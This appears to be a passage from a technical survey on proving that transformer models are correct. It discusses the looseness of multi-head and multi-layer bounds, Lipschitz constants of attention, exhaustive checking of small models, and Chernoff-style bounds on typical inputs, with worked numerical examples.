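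These results all concern a single layer. Stambler and colleagues write that Lipschitz constants would extend the method to deeper models, but that the resulting bounds would be too loose to be useful. *EntroPrefill* (2026) proves that low attention to a token in the early layers does not by itself limit the token's effect on the final output.

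## Do the bounds survive more heads and layers, or should typical inputs be bounded instead?

The tightest bounds so far apply to one attention head in one layer. With several heads they stay sound but become looser, and extending them through several layers has mostly given bounds too large to prove anything. An alternative is to prove that the model is right on typical inputs instead of on every input.

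### Several heads share the same tokens

When a layer has several heads, their contributions add. Each contribution is a ratio with its own denominator, but the same tokens determine all of them. Suppose one head is the earlier made-up head with tokens A and B, and a second head is identical except that A and B exchange their scores and values. With 20 free positions:

| Free positions | First head | Second head | Total |
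|---|---|---|---|
| All A | −1.24 | −0.32 | −1.55 |
| Half A, half B | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| All B | −0.32 | −1.24 | −1.55 |
| Separate worst cases, added | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.63 |

The worst sequence is now mixed, so the pure-sequence theorem fails for the total. Adding the separate worst cases still gives a valid bound, but it can be too loose to prove the model correct. If the direct path favours the wrong answer by 1, the right answer wins by at least 0.20 on every filling, but the separate bounds allow the wrong answer to win by 0.37.

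The level test doesn't carry over directly either. To compare a sum of two ratios with a level, we have to multiply by both denominators, which gives products of terms from different positions. The best token for one position then depends on the tokens at the others.

This problem is hard in general. According to *Quadratic Transform for Fractional Programming in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025), maximising a sum of ratios is NP-complete even when every numerator and denominator is linear, and problems with 20 ratios already take too long to solve exactly. *Convexification Techniques for Fractional Programs* (2023) notes that minimising even one ratio plus a linear function is NP-hard when the variables are binary.

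Choosing which products a shop should stock is a closely parallel problem. If each customer picks one product with softmax probabilities, the expected revenue is a softmax-weighted average of prices, the same kind of formula as a head contribution. *A Conic Integer Programming Approach to Constrained Assortment Optimization* (2017) reports that the best selection is easy to find for one type of customer but NP-hard for a mixture of types.

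These results allow arbitrary coefficients. The scores and values of a trained head follow a pattern, so a particular two-head model could still be easy. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) also describes an approximation method by Mittal and Schulz. For a fixed number of ratios with no negative coefficients, the method gets within any chosen percentage of the maximum, provided a related exact-sum problem is tractable. We could remove negative values by adding a constant to all the values in a head, but the percentage would then apply to the larger total. The bound on the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of ratios, which is a problem for a model like GPT-2 small, with 12 heads in each layer.

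We can adapt the level test to two heads. Suppose some sequence takes the first head to level L₁ and the second to level L₂. Then the sum of (v − L)e^(a+b) over positions is at least zero for each head, and so is any positively weighted total of the two sums. This total has one term per position, so we can maximize it by choosing the best token for each position separately. If the largest total is negative, no sequence reaches both levels.

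In the example, the wrong answer can win only if the two contributions add up to at least −1. Neither can exceed −0.316, so both must be at least −0.684, and one of them must be at least −0.5. With weights of 0.83 on the head at −0.684 and 1 on the head at −0.5, the largest weighted total is −1.23. By symmetry, the same holds with the heads exchanged, so two tests prove that the model is right. With more heads, we would need a grid of levels whose size grows exponentially with the number of heads.

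Existing verifiers generally bound the heads separately. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute one bound for each head and each query position and add them up. In their test, a one-block, four-head model classified 70.8% of clothing images correctly, but the verifier certified only 14.0% for pixel changes of up to 0.02. Some of the other images may really be vulnerable, and the MLP after the attention layer also loosens the bound, so we can't attribute the whole gap to bounding the heads separately.

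Stambler and colleagues concatenate the heads' outputs into one vector, so the largest change in any entry is the largest change within any one head. The bound loosens at the next matrix instead, because that matrix's Lipschitz constant allows for all the entries changing by that amount in the most harmful directions.

### The second layer reads mixtures

A second-layer head reads vectors that the first layer has already mixed with information from other tokens. Even with a vocabulary of 64 and attention only to earlier positions, the fourth position can hold up to 16.8 million different vectors.

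We could replace these vectors with ranges. Each entry of a weighted average lies between that entry's smallest and largest values, so we can bound every entry and then every second-layer score. But the vectors at all positions depend on the same tokens, and separate ranges ignore this, so the verifier must again allow for combinations such as A's value with B's score. The query vector varies too, so each score is a sum of products in which both factors are uncertain.

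Pure sequences, in which all the free tokens are the same, also stop being a natural worst case. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on a first-layer head that records the token before each position. Pure sequences hardly use this mechanism. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list the exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem and suggest induction heads as a toy model for studying it.

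One way to avoid the exponential growth is to carry an error bound from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* does this with a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes the activations of many layers with one list of features. If the description is off by at most ε before a layer, and the layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K, the error afterwards is at most:

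Kε + e

e is the new error the description adds at this layer. If K is 2 and e is 1 at every layer, the bound reaches 4,095 after 12 layers. In the experiments on small language models, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the full model. They also bounded the loss on a dataset, which is a weaker target than bounding the error on every possible input.

### Lipschitz bounds on attention

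The factor K is a Lipschitz constant, which may not exist for attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the input vectors can be arbitrarily large.

The argument is easiest to follow when each vector is a single number. If the number at the query position is 0, all the scores are equal and the head outputs the plain average of the numbers. A small change at the query position then shifts attention towards one end of the range. How fast the output moves depends on the variance of the numbers, which has no upper limit.

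A finite vocabulary removes this obstacle because, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, a finite set of inputs is bounded, so a constant exists. The constant can still be large, since doubling all the numbers in the one-number example quadruples the variance. Kim and colleagues propose a different attention function that uses the distance between queries and keys and has a finite constant for inputs of any size. Their bound on this constant grows roughly as log n in one of the two norms they study, but it does not apply to models with ordinary attention.

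Later work has tightened the constants for ordinary attention near a given input. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a bound that depends on how a head spreads its attention, and reports that it is tighter than earlier bounds on 5,000 images in a large vision transformer. But a proof about every input would need the largest such bound over all attention patterns that can occur. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that these bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs.

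The constants of successive layers multiply, which helps explain why Stambler and colleagues don't expect them to give useful bounds for deeper models. Another option is to keep the constants small during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for language models with 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They removed layer normalization, divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, and limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step.

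| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 10^264 | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its bound is probably far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Its observed behaviour therefore does not suggest a magnification of 10^264.

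Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 does little to limit how much the logits can change when one token replaces another. Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by the root mean square of their entries and cap embeddings at 1. Replacing a token can therefore change its embedding by up to 2, and the bound allows the logits to change by up to 20 in the same measure. Lipschitz constants are better suited to small perturbations than to arbitrary text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) similarly argues that global Lipschitz limits suppress the selective attention that makes transformers capable, and that the certificates are too weak to justify this loss.

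### Results for trained models with several layers

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also shows that a sound verifier that can only run the model, without looking at its weights, must try every input in the worst case. This is practical for small enough inputs, even with several layers.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, took this approach with four-layer models that have two heads and two MLPs per layer. The task is to report how often each symbol occurs in the input. The models use discrete attention instead of softmax, so a head either copies from one selected position or adds up all positions that match a rule. Five retrained models gave the right answer on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven symbols drawn from a set of six.

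The same study shows how sampling can miss errors. Before the retraining, one model scored 100% on its test sample but answered "six" when the input was seven copies of the symbol 4. It had counted correctly, but it could not output "seven" because no training example had required that answer. Another model with the same architecture failed on 42 of the 335,922 sequences, all with some symbol repeated six or seven times. A random test of 2,000 sequences would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

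Lee and colleagues also used a solver that translates the model into logical constraints. On a harder counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven, including a start marker, and did not finish within eight hours for length eight. They ran the model on every input of length eight instead, so analyzing the model's internals saved no work here. The results don't extend to longer inputs.

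Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, works with a much larger model but a much smaller set of inputs. Somani took a model the size of GPT-2 small, replaced softmax with sparsemax (a piecewise-linear alternative), removed layer normalization, and replaced selected attention heads with short symbolic programs. The proof covers a circuit with three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. On all 1,280 declared prompts, the circuit chooses correctly, and small changes to its final vector can't reverse that choice. All the checks took 67 seconds in total.

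The circuit leaves out most of the model, and Somani makes no claim about other prompts or the unmodified model. On a similar task with brackets, however, the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads. Somani concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".

### Bounding typical inputs

Training may not produce models that satisfy a bound over every input. The LessWrong post *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* argues that a model may rely on any property that nearly all its training data has. For example, if the inputs are 100 fair coin flips, a model could rely on there being between 35 and 65 heads, which is false less than 0.2% of the time. The claim that the model is right on every input would then be false, so it could not be proved. The post proposes proving that the model is right on a "typical set"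 of inputs and then bounding the probability that an input falls outside it.

Its example is a one-layer model that finds the largest number, like the running model. Fix the query token, the maximum and one wrong answer. The wrong answer wins only if a sum with one term per position is positive, where each term is an exponential weight times a value. (The direct path adds a constant to each value.) Call the terms X_1 to X_n. If the tokens are independent, then for any positive λ:

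P(X_1 + … + X_n > 0) ≤ E[e^(λX_1)] × … × E[e^(λX_n)]

This is a Chernoff bound. For any positive λ, e^(λ × sum) is above 1 whenever the sum is positive, so the probability of a positive sum can't exceed the average of that exponential. If the tokens are independent, this average can be computed by multiplying together the average of each token's exponential. A computer can then search for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

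Fixing the maximum makes the tokens slightly dependent, so the post treats each arrangement of the maximum's positions separately. It then adds the bounds for all the wrong answers, which loosens the result only slightly if usually just one wrong answer is likely to outscore the correct one. (The post's formula for the direct path should use the query token instead of the token at each position, but correcting this doesn't change the method.) The post reports no certified accuracy for a trained model.

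A rough calculation with typical figures from the running model shows the possible gain. Suppose the input has 20 positions, the query token is 60, and the other 19 numbers are random and below 60. Attending to 60 lowers the score of the wrong answer, 59, by 22. Attending to 59 raises it by the same amount, but each 59 gets only 1/3.44 as much attention as the 60. If nothing else matters, the model is wrong when the input contains at least four copies of 59.

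| Method | Share of sequences it leaves uncertified |
|---|---|
| Pure sequences | 27% |
| Chernoff bound | 0.47% |
| Exact count | 0.024% |

The pure-sequence method again does not cover any sequence that contains a 59, whereas the Chernoff bound uses the fact that four or more copies are rare. The Chernoff bound is still proven, but it is a bound on a probability.

Ordinary testing is a serious alternative to a Chernoff bound. If a model makes no errors on 100,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below about 0.003%. A Chernoff bound has no sampling error and can certify failure rates far too small to measure by testing. But it requires a formula for the input distribution, and the version above also requires independent tokens. Real text meets neither condition, although we can still test a model on samples of it.

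### Estimates in place of proofs

A further step is to drop the requirement of proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study estimates that assume the average of a product equals the product of the averages unless there is an argument that the two quantities are correlated. New arguments can revise such an estimate in either direction, while a valid proof stays valid. They define a "heuristic estimator" that would make these estimates systematically and list properties it should have, but they found no existing candidate with all of them.

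This approach suits the compounding errors that Gross and colleagues encountered, and the Topos Institute slides list heuristic arguments as one possible remedy. For the leftover matrix product in the running model, the estimate from independent random entries was 29% too low, while the factor-by-factor bound was 52 times too high. The estimate is much closer to the true value, but because it is too low, a guarantee based on it would have been false.

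Estimates can also extend to models with several layers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how likely small transformers are to produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. One method extrapolated from the distribution of the model's logits. Another searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the search. Both methods did better than random sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation.

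### Adversaries and changes in the inputs

The main argument for covering every input is that the distribution may change. In the example with 60 and 59, if the source produces 59 a quarter of the time, the probability of at least four copies rises from 0.024% to 74%. Someone trying to break the model can also write 59 four times. The LessWrong post gives the input 62, 62, …, 62, 63 as a likely failure. Neither a Chernoff bound for uniform inputs nor a test on random ones protects against these cases.

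A proof that a model is right on every sequence would hold for any source of inputs. The 95.3% certified accuracy of the running model is weaker, because an adversary can choose from the other 4.7%. However, the proof covers a known set of sequences, those whose smaller numbers all passed the test for their group. A system could check each incoming sequence and refuse any that the proof doesn't cover. Every answer it then gave would be right, whoever chose the input. It would refuse about 4.7% of uniformly random sequences, and possibly far more from another source.

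A typical-input bound can support a claim about average performance when the distribution is known and nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. A heuristic estimate can help decide which failures to investigate, or give a figure for a deep model where every known bound is vacuous. Neither can rule out a failure that an adversary has a reason to look for.
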